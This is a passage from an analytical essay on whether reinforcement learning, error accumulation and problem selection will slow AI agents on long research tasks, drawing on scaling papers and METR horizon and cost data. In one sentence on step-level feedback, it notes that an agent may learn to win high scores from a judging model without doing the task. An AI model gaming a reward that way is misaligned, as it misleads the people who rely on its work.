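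The curves also provide little evidence about long tasks. AIME problems stay the same length throughout training, so the curves show that reinforcement learning has diminishing returns on short problems. Developers would face these diminishing returns even if their training tasks never got longer. Testing premise 1 would require comparing curves for tasks of different lengths.

### Measurements since the early curves

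Patel's complaint in December 2025 that reinforcement learning had no well-fitted public trend is now only partly true. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the paper that introduced ScaleRL, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to find one. It describes a model's score R after training compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

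R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted the score up to 100,000 hours.

The middle of this curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in compute there adds about the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this pattern for a commercial model, whose scores rose with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model hadn't trained on.

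Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found the same pattern in chess, where they could repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained small models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, counting an attempt as a success only if every move was right. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% for their smallest model.

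At least one company has gone well beyond that share. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model in February 2026. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), the training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining did.

The predictions are less reliable outside the subject a model trains on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on maths problems. They fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The predictions held up well for maths but less well for coding and planning. The model trained only on maths stayed close to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code began to level off.

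These papers show that returns to reinforcement learning diminish in a fairly regular way, at least over modest ranges of compute. None of them varies the length of the training tasks while holding all else equal, so the central effect in premise 1 still has no published measurement.

### Stronger starting models

A task's success rate depends on the model's horizon as well as the task's length. A model with a one-hour horizon almost always fails a fifty-hour task, while a model with a fifty-hour horizon succeeds half the time. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% gives 12 times as much information per attempt and cuts the compute per success by a factor of 50. A developer who lengthens training tasks only as fast as the model improves can therefore avoid most of the inefficiency caused by rare successes.

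Before reinforcement learning begins, developers raise the success rate through mid-training, which is further pretraining on text that resembles the target work, such as records of agents using tools. Millidge argues that mid-training has become more important because ordinary web text contains few examples of such work. Using a larger model also helps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes a comparison from the ScaleRL experiments in which a larger model matched the score of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

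This reply deals with only part of the premise. In the example, a better starting model can raise the fifty-hour task from 0.013 to 0.17 bits per million tokens. It can't close the remaining 600-fold gap between 0.17 and 100 unless it also does the task in fewer tokens.

### More feedback from each attempt

In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel applied this worry only to "a naive policy gradient world", meaning one where training reinforces everything in a successful attempt. Much recent research on agents tries to avoid this by scoring individual steps.

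One method, GiGPO, looks for states that recur across attempts. If the agent reaches the same state in two attempts and then takes different actions, the later results provide evidence about those actions. Other methods train a second model to judge each step. This model can give feedback hundreds of times in a long attempt, but it can also be wrong, and the agent may learn to get high scores from it instead of doing the task. Ord considers the simpler option of giving partial credit at the end, but doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from such a score.

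*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much credit each turn of a long web search deserved. Agents trained with these estimates began improving earlier and converged faster than agents trained on final outcomes, and what they learned carried over to searches on the open web.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) gives the clearest numbers on the effect of length. It introduces FACTOR, a method that gives each action its own share of the credit, and compares it with a method that spreads credit evenly. On simulated household tasks, FACTOR raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points in attempts of up to five actions, 1.4 points in those of 6 to 10, 3.4 points in those of 11 to 20, and 5.6 points in those of 21 or more. In the longest group, success rose from 82.6% to 88.2%, which eliminated about a third of the failures, compared with only about 7% in the shortest group.

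This result supports both sides, because giving every action equal credit apparently does more harm in longer attempts, as premise 1 would predict, but a better method recovers some of the loss. However, the figures come from a single training run per method, and 21 household actions are very different from a week of research.

Very long attempts also exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how Cursor trains its model to pause, summarise its work and continue from the summary. Cursor uses the final score to train the summaries along with the rest of the attempt, so the model can learn from tasks with hundreds of actions. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, this halved the errors caused by compressing the text and used a fifth of the tokens, compared with a carefully written prompt.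 In one case the model worked through 170 turns, repeatedly condensing more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000.

The technique makes longer training tasks possible, but an attempt can still end in a single score. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists better algorithms for using long-term training signals as future work.

### Learning on short tasks first

If a developer in the example uses 6 million tokens each on five-minute tasks and a fifty-hour task, the short tasks supply 600 bits and the long one supplies one. If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, the long task may need only that one bit, and the compute needed for training hardly depends on task length. If they don't carry over, the 600 bits from the short tasks are of little use for long work.

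The experiments so far favour starting with short attempts at a task. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents that search through text and images, allowing them few tool calls at first and eventually up to 75 turns. The reasoning was that extra turns only give an agent that can't yet search well more opportunities to fail. When a comparison run allowed 75 turns from the start, its early results were close to those of a 25-turn run but got worse with further training.

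*Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the permitted length during training. Halfway through, its runs used 25% fewer tokens per step than standard GRPO, and at the end they used 11% fewer than the least efficient alternative. The best length varied by benchmark. Allowing 50 interactions helped on tasks involving several apps but made training unstable on a test of calling software functions.

These savings are small next to a factor of 600. The larger benefit of a curriculum, an ordering of tasks from easy to hard, is that it keeps the success rate up as the tasks get longer. This seems to reduce the compute that training needs without improving the final result, since the abstract of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* lists the curriculum among the details that mainly affect compute efficiency and hardly change the maximum performance. That still counts against premise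 1, because the premise is about efficiency.

Training on long tasks can also teach habits that hurt performance on short ones. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on records of different lengths. Those trained on the longest records were best at recovering from errors, but they often kept going after they had a working solution, and sometimes broke it. On one text-editor task, the agent trained on the longest records succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23 rounds on average, while the agent trained on records half as long succeeded in five of eight and took 13 rounds. So developers can't simply replace short tasks with long ones.

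### Goedecke's answers to Patel

Goedecke gives three reasons why longer training tasks might not have visibly slowed progress. First, developers may be using the same chips far more efficiently. He thinks the efficiency of a large training system depends less on brilliant ideas than on the number of stupid mistakes in it. He cites a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers at too low a precision, which can make the total badly wrong. Fixing a few mistakes like that could more than make up for the extra compute that longer tasks need.

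This is plausible, but Goedecke has no figures for how much such fixes have helped. A developer can also fix each bug only once. Because bug fixes help training on short tasks too, they would offset the slowdown from longer tasks, but long tasks would still yield less per unit of compute than short ones.

His second reason is that people are bad at judging intelligence. They easily notice the mistakes of a system less capable than themselves, but struggle to rank systems that are about as capable or more so. Progress in "raw intelligence" might therefore have slowed without anybody being able to tell. This casts doubt on casual impressions of new models, but less on measured task lengths, which don't rely on impressions.

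The third reason bears most directly on premise 1. Goedecke argues that the usefulness of agents depends on traits other than intelligence, such as working memory, familiarity with tools and persistence. He mentions an Apple paper in which models failed at long versions of a puzzle because they would not attempt a solution that took hundreds of steps, although they could do any smaller part of it. He guesses that training on longer and longer records of agents at work made models less likely to give up. If so, part of the growth in task length came from a change of habit, which may take very little information to learn.

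### Whether bits measure useful learning

The amount of information a model receives matters most when it has to learn something it couldn't have guessed. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs in which models memorised a random number between 1 and N. Showing a model the answer supplies log₂ N bits, while a right-or-wrong score supplies at most one bit. Models needed far more attempts to learn from scores than from answers, as the theory predicts.

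In most reinforcement learning on language models, unlike in that experiment, the model can often already solve the problem before training. Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies their model used before and after training. On one programming question, the model used three strategies across 16 attempts before training, and only one of those three across 16 attempts afterward. Choosing one strategy out of three takes only 1.6 bits of information.

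But training can also bring out unfamiliar strategies. In 12.7% of the trained model's answers, the strategy had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question, though some of these strategies may have been too rare to show up. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that in chess, training on hard puzzles brought out correct moves that the model had almost never considered, but also strengthened some wrong moves.

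Millidge offers two observations that suggest bits of feedback per token are a poor measure of useful learning. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within ten training steps, when the model has received very few scores. It also works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides feedback on every token. Millidge's explanation is that most of the feedback on individual tokens has nothing to do with whether the attempt succeeds, so it acts as noise.

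Both observations are a practitioner's general impressions, and Millidge calls the essay speculative. But they are enough to show that a millionfold difference in bits doesn't produce a millionfold difference in learning. Millidge also accepts that the shortage of bits is real. Reinforcement learning works when the model needs a small, precise change, but it can't teach something as large as a language from scratch.

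How much the shortage of training signal matters for long tasks depends on how much new material a model has to learn. If a week's work mostly takes the same skills as an hour's work, plus persistence and good notes, a few bits may be enough. The shortage will matter much more if a week's work takes a large stock of judgement that short tasks never require. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

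Ord suggests that this shortage may make a model's improvements narrower. He thinks reinforcement learning can greatly improve the skills it trains, but brings fewer unplanned improvements in other skills than larger pretraining runs did. The evidence is mixed. Meta's model improved on tasks it hadn't trained on, but when Cheng and colleagues trained two different models on the same maths problems, one often improved on other subjects where the other got worse. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes companies hiring at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, which they would hardly do if training one skill readily improved skills in other fields. If Ord is right, scores on trained skills could keep rising quickly while performance on long tasks outside those skills improves much more slowly.

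## Why long tasks cost more to complete

Premise 2 concerns the compute used to run a trained model. A ten-hour task takes more compute than a one-hour task, but it also takes a person more paid hours, so AI would be at no disadvantage if compute rose only in proportion to task length. The premise therefore requires that each hour of finished work take more compute when it is part of a longer task. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate.

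### A constant rate of failure

The simplest version of this idea gives an agent the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that if h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so an agent that can do the first can't necessarily do the second by carrying on. The formula implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given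 length about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results for six agents. It fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It was slightly too optimistic about reliability, because it implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. It fitted the human results badly. The people in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but the human results also combine stronger and weaker experts, which alone would make the success rate fall more slowly.

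In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives the original model, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent has one chance in 1,024 of succeeding under the original model and one chance in 16 if k is 0.6. A person with the same horizon would have about one chance in five.

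The lower k could come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate per hour, low for easy tasks and high for hard ones. Agents rarely complete the long, hard tasks, so most of their successes on long tasks are on easy ones, and the overall curve flattens even though each task's failure rate stays constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of this kind can produce any curve of METR's type with β no greater than 1.

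Zhao then looked for better evidence in repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. In METR's original data, the five strongest models succeeded on both runs more often than that, which points to a failure rate that rises during a task. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. No version of the analysis gave clear evidence of a falling rate. All of this assumes that a long task is like a short one that lasts longer, and METR's data can't test that because each task has only one length.

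### Retrying the whole task or part of it

Under Ord's original model, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at a ten-hour task once in 1,024 attempts, so one success takes 10,240 hours' worth of work on average. An agent that noticed each fatal mistake at once but had to restart from the beginning would still need about 1,500 hours' worth.

Now suppose somebody can check the work after each hour and repeat only the hour that failed. Each hour takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes 20 hours' worth of work, twice its length. In general, a task of length T with a check after every stretch of length s takes

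T × 2^(s/h)

The overhead depends on the distance between checks and not on the length of the task.

| Distance between checks | Chance of passing each stretch | Work per finished ten-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 in 1,024 | 10,240 hours |
| 5 hours | 1 in 32 | 320 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 in 2 | 20 hours |
| 6 minutes | 93% | 10.7 hours |

With k = 0.6, retrying the whole task takes about 160 hours' worth of work, so hourly checks reduce the work by a factor of 8, compared with 512 in the original model. The size of the saving is therefore very uncertain, but in both models checking hourly takes much less work than starting again.

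But checks take work and can miss errors. If each one takes 15 minutes of work, hourly checks raise the total from 20 hours to 25, and checks every six minutes raise it from 10.7 to about 38. Missed errors are worse. If hourly checks let through one failure in ten, the finished task would be correct only 39% of the time, and the work per correct result would rise to about 47 hours, even with a perfect check at the end.

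Retrying also works only if failures are partly due to luck. A success rate of one in 16 could mean that an agent has a small chance on every task, or that it always completes one task in 16 and never the rest. In the second case, retrying doesn't help. METR's agents are somewhere in between, since repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way.

How much compute a long task takes depends heavily on whether anyone can check intermediate results. A review of capability measures by METR (2026) includes some evidence on this. AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on its first try, but more than 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and more than 30% with a million. When no program can check the answers, and a majority vote or a model trained to judge them picks the best one, extra tries stop helping after several hundred.

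Much research falls between these cases. A program can check that experimental code runs, but finding out whether a training method works on large models may take a large training run. A small run uses less compute but sometimes makes a bad idea look good, and the project then builds on a mistake that nobody has noticed.

### Small improvements and long tasks

The strongest argument against premise 2 uses the same arithmetic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into steps and assumes that each step fails independently with probability ε and that the model never corrects a mistake. The model then completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so its horizon, the task length it completes half the time, is about 0.69/ε steps.

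A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has a horizon of 69 steps. If its error rate falls to 0.5%, the horizon doubles to 138, and at 0.1% it is 693. The first improvement raises the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.5%. Task length can therefore keep growing even when scores on short tests barely move and progress seems to be running out.

In Ord's example, the number of attempts needed rises steeply as the task gets longer because the model stays the same, but it also falls steeply if the model improves. For the agent facing a ten-hour task with no intermediate checks, halving the failure rate cuts the number of attempts from 1,024 to 32, and halving it again leaves about 6. The need for retries is a serious obstacle only for tasks far beyond the current horizon, which is getting longer.

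*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a standard formula for pretraining that halving an error rate only by making pretraining runs larger takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, the tenfold yearly growth in METR's horizons would have needed more than three million times as much compute each year. Nobody increased compute by nearly that much, so either the errors fell mostly for other reasons, such as reinforcement learning and better tools, or the formula describes errors in agents' work badly. In either case, past growth in horizons doesn't guarantee that the next halving will take little compute.

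The value of a halving also depends on how somebody uses the model. Fogelson and colleagues compare an engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours with one who wants the agent to do the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. The first gains less and less from better models, because success between checks can't exceed 100%, while the second keeps gaining as the error rate falls. In the table above, an agent checked every six minutes already uses close to the minimum compute, so a longer horizon would save very little compute, though it would save the person checking a lot of time.

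### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan and no outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

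Almost all the models got the first step right. When they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer, but accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on.

Accuracy might have fallen because the text became too long for the model to handle, or because the model's own mistakes led it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation to vary the share that were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfect when all the earlier answers were right, so length alone was not the problem for them. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text, so a record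 full of errors may make another error more likely.

This would make long tasks require even more compute than Ord's original model implies. But the effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Writing out the reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In a test that supplied all the words at once, large models that didn't write out their reasoning could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 added 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432.

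Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their totals used up the context window, and some models made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Deleting the older turns helped a lot, but a running total needs only the latest value, whereas a researcher who forgot last week's experiments would probably repeat them.

The effect seems to occur outside the arithmetic task too. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved agents building on or repeating their own errors. These judgements are subjective, and the models are now old. The experiments show that errors compound and that better training can remove one important cause. But the arithmetic task supplied a plan and gave no credit for correcting a mistake, so the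 experiments provide little evidence about projects in which the agent has to revise the plan as it goes.

### What long runs have cost

In 2024, people gained much more from extra time than AI agents did. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared 61 human experts with agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on METR's seven machine learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were split across several attempts and only the best one counted, so the last comparison shows the effect of more attempts, not longer ones. Agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, but most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero.

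According to METR's July 2026 review, agents still usually do better at low spending and people at high spending. In a study published the same week, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. The study tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated very roughly that people spent $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement.

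Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run on compute and operating costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. People had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest in total.

This result complicates the retry argument. A speedrun consists of small improvements, each of which can be checked by timing a run, so it should suit an agent that works in short, verified steps. The agents still ran out of useful improvements after spending at most a few thousand dollars. They probably lacked good ideas, since accumulated errors can't explain much of that. The study tested models up to Opus 4.8, and stronger ones have appeared since.

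METR economist Cunningham (2026) concludes more broadly in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. If so, buying more attempts from the same model will seldom complete a much longer task.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) suggests that longer horizons may have come from heavier spending. Ord took a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grew with the budget per task, and divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. At their most economical, models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the models' maximum horizons. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons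 also tended to cost more per hour, so Ord concluded that practical use would fall increasingly behind METR's trend.

He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and probably too high. A larger problem is that his method divides the chart's spending limit, the most an agent could spend on any one task, by the model's horizon. A model's fitted horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to cover those expensive tasks. Dividing it by the shorter horizon therefore makes a typical task look far more expensive than it was.

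A later reanalysis of METR's public data avoided this by pricing the tokens that agents used. Successful attempts near a model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share did not rise as horizons grew. The doubling time was still about three months when spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost. Agents probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the 3% figure too low, but including failed attempts made a large difference only for a few of OpenAI's early reasoning models. This evidence is better than Ord's, and it counts against the idea that the trend up to early 2026 depended on increasingly lavish spending.

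If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would be paid for the task, about 33 attempts cost as much as one person. In Ord's original model, a task five times as long as the horizon takes 32 attempts, so it would cost slightly less than a person. A task ten times as long as the horizon would cost about 31 times as much as a person, or about half as much as a person if k is 0.6. These calculations assume that an attempt costs the same share of human pay at any task length and that identifying a successful attempt costs nothing.

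### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

If costs fell 13-fold in a year, the cost of the ten-hour task would drop from 31 times a person's pay to 2.4 times. A better model would help far more. If horizons instead grew tenfold in that year, the task would fall within the new horizon, and two attempts at 3% each would cost 6% of a person's pay. For most users with a task far beyond the current horizon, waiting a year is better than buying a thousand attempts.

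The fall in price that Epoch AI estimates doesn't necessarily offset the extra cost of long tasks, though. The estimate is for fixed benchmark scores, and long agent runs may not get cheaper at the same rate. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper, as well as because models use less compute. The estimate also covers only abilities that some model already has. METR's review quotes Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a fixed level of capability becomes dramatically cheaper while performance at the frontier keeps requiring more spending.

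High running costs therefore delay when a new ability becomes affordable. If a model can first do month-long projects at ten times the price of a person, and its price falls 13-fold each year, it would match the person's price in about 11 months. This delay would slow the overall trend only if each new ability started out more expensive, relative to a person, than the one before.

### Splitting a project into parts

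A company might avoid long tasks by dividing a project among many agents. Cotra observes that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long software project can have separate teams for the checkout page and the inventory system, and teams can nearly always split a multi-year project into smaller ones.

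If this holds generally, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to carry out projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the project, others would do the parts, and all would keep careful records. Agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than human teams do. By early 2026, they had already built imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months.

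Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from a shared understanding that a list of tickets can't capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough to do without that understanding might itself take two months. A third of the project would then still be a long task, requiring people or agents with a time horizon of months.

Splitting a task also doesn't reduce errors on its own. If ten agents each do a one-hour part with a 50% chance of success and nobody checks the parts, the chance that all ten are right is still one in 1,024. Working in parallel saves calendar time, but saving compute requires testing each part separately. Parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined.

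Some research is easy to split into parts that agents can work on at the same time, such as testing a hundred settings of a training method, searching different parts of the literature, or repeating an experiment on several models. A person can then inspect each result separately. Research is hard to split when each experiment depends on the last one's result, because nobody can write the later instructions in advance. Cotra's example of a task that may truly take a year is a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture until a breakthrough comes. Halfway through, the mathematician may have no finished part to hand over and no way to test whether an approach is promising or a dead end.

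## What finding a good problem involves and why it is hard to train

Premise 3 is that AI systems will improve at finding problems later than at solving given ones, because feedback on finding problems is slow and ambiguous. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that researchers have to choose a direction before they have an objective that anyone can check.

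A research group at an AI company might have enough chips for one large project this year. It could try to stop agents from losing track of long jobs, reduce the memory that training needs, or find out why a model gives different answers to the same question. Choosing among these is problem-finding. Suppose the group chooses the first and aims to halve failures on 100 test jobs. Planning then means deciding the order of the work, such as building the test jobs before changing the model. Choosing the next experiment means deciding whether to try better note-taking or a longer context window first. Solving the problem means getting one of these changes to work. The group can judge its plan, experiments and solution by counting failures on the test jobs, but it had no such measure when it chose the project.

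In practice these activities overlap, since an experiment may produce an odd result that leads to a better question than the original. But a model can be good at one and bad at another, so a high score on TasteVal, where the problem is fixed, doesn't establish skill at finding problems.

### What makes a problem good

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a useful scientific question is one that nobody has answered but that observation, experiment or proof could answer. The answer should affect other beliefs or applications, and it should be important enough to justify the resources. A rough formula combines these requirements:

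expected value per unit of compute = p × (V + W) / c

V is the value of the solution itself, W is the value of the further work it makes possible, p is the chance of solving the problem, and c is the compute an attempt uses.

W is often the hardest of these to estimate. It is low for many of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One researcher told Scientific American that these are mostly individual problems whose solutions may have no broader implications. For other problems, the method someone invents while working on them matters more than the answer. The formula also ignores what people learn from failed attempts, so it undervalues ambitious problems.

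An invented example shows how much the choice of problem can matter. A field has 100 open problems, of which ten are worth 20 points each and the other 90 are worth one point each. There is enough compute for ten attempts, and each attempt uses the same amount. A strong solver succeeds on 80% of its attempts but picks problems at random. Its average pick is worth 2.9 points, so it can expect about 23 points in total. A weaker solver succeeds on 40% of its attempts, but half of its picks are 20-point problems. Its average pick is worth 10.5 points, so it can expect 42 points in total.

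Even if the strong solver never failed, it would score only 29 points. The weaker solver would match the original strong solver's score if just a quarter of the problems it picked were valuable.

The result reverses if each solver can make ten times as many attempts. Both can then try all 100 problems, and the strong solver gets 232 points to the weaker one's 116. Good selection is worth most when solvers can attempt only a few problems. Even when they can attempt them all, someone has to notice which eight of the strong solver's 80 solutions are the valuable ones.

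### Why the feedback is poor

The value of a problem may take years to become clear, which is too long to provide feedback in a training run of a few months. Researchers often can't even tell whether they are making progress. The mathematician Michael Freedman (Freedman, 2026, in *Mathematicians*) recalls that the cryptographer Adi Shamir stopped working on P versus NP because he realised that no test could distinguish working on it from doing nothing. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

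A few choices of problem also matter far more than the rest. In an essay for Interconnects, Lambert contrasts trial and error on narrow measures, which improves a model a little at a time, with the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning for o1. Suppose one choice in 1,000 is worth more than all the others combined. If each training batch had 300 choices, 74% of batches would contain no such choice. From those batches, the model would learn what separates slightly useful problems from useless ones, which may have little to do with what makes a problem important.

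Nobody sees what would have happened if researchers had chosen a different problem, either. A developer training a model to write code can run the same task 16 times and compare the results, but a laboratory that spends a year on one idea can't repeat that year with another. If a rival would have found the same result a month later, choosing the problem gained only a month. A problem may also look well chosen only because a famous group worked on it and others followed.

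Asking experts instead would give quicker feedback, but experts disagree. In a pilot study, Trehan and Chopra showed ten people the goal and results of a machine learning project and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Excluding abstentions, people chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. If the authors were always right, one such judgement would carry about 0.035 bits of information, while a program's pass or fail result can carry up to one bit. The study is small, and the authors may sometimes have been wrong. But if there was often no right answer, training on such judgements would be even harder.

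Developers may therefore train models on whatever is easy to score. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI tools already pull scientists towards problems with plenty of data and a simple measure of success. One of its examples is the search for solid-state battery materials. A system can look for materials that conduct ions well, but only because people chose to target conductivity rather than, say, ease of manufacture. Battery researchers would have to judge which of these properties currently holds the technology back.

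Agents can already come up with their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents did this in five consecutive runs and turned each question into a revised paper without research input from people. Their questions clustered where data were openly available. The instructions set the general area, and changing one sentence in them moved the agents from computer caches and document retrieval to societal problems. Completing a paper shows that the question was feasible (p in the formula) but gives little evidence about V or W.

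Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks the obstacle goes beyond training. Reed argues that good problems come from contact with customers, markets and the physical world, so automated researchers confined to a data centre would lack worthwhile problems, however capable they were, and would improve their scores on tests that no longer measured anything useful. This argument is persuasive for medicine or running a company, but less so for AI research, because a laboratory can observe its own models' failures every day.

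### Ways to learn selection, or to need less of it

The delay matters less if models learn from choices that people made long ago. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024, matching papers by field and date. They trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 70% to 83%, and the trained model did equally well on papers from 2025.

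So a model can learn something about what a scientific community values without waiting years for each judgment. But an abstract usually includes the results, so the model was judging finished work, while a researcher has to choose a problem before the results exist. Abandoned projects are missing from the data. Trehan and Chopra add that citations partly reflect the prestige of authors and journals. The papers from 2025 had little time to collect citations, so the test on them measures early attention more than lasting importance.

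Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose follow-up research, using the trained judge to score its ideas. An ensemble of judges preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model. This is weaker evidence than a successful experiment, because a model trained to score well with one judge may score well with similar judges without producing better ideas.

Another approach is to train models to forecast the results of experiments. A large laboratory runs many experiments, and it can hide the results from a model and then use them to score the model's predictions. Better forecasts would help a model avoid projects that are likely to fail, but they would help it judge whether a success would matter only when the measured result is itself the goal, such as a lower training cost.

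Small experiments can also provide quick feedback on an idea. Trehan and Chopra cite work by Si and colleagues, who used the results of experiments run on graphics chips to improve research ideas generated by language models. This works best when somebody has already decided what to measure and when a small experiment predicts results at full scale. Much of AI research meets the first condition, since many projects aim to get a better model from the same compute. The second is harder to meet because small runs can mislead.

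The last option is to solve so many problems that choosing between them hardly matters. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open mathematical problems to a model and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of compute. If each failed attempt used as much, the total cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. At that price, trying all 4,000 is more sensible than paying experts to choose the best ten. This approach would be impossible if every attempt required a large training run.

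### Mathematics in 2026

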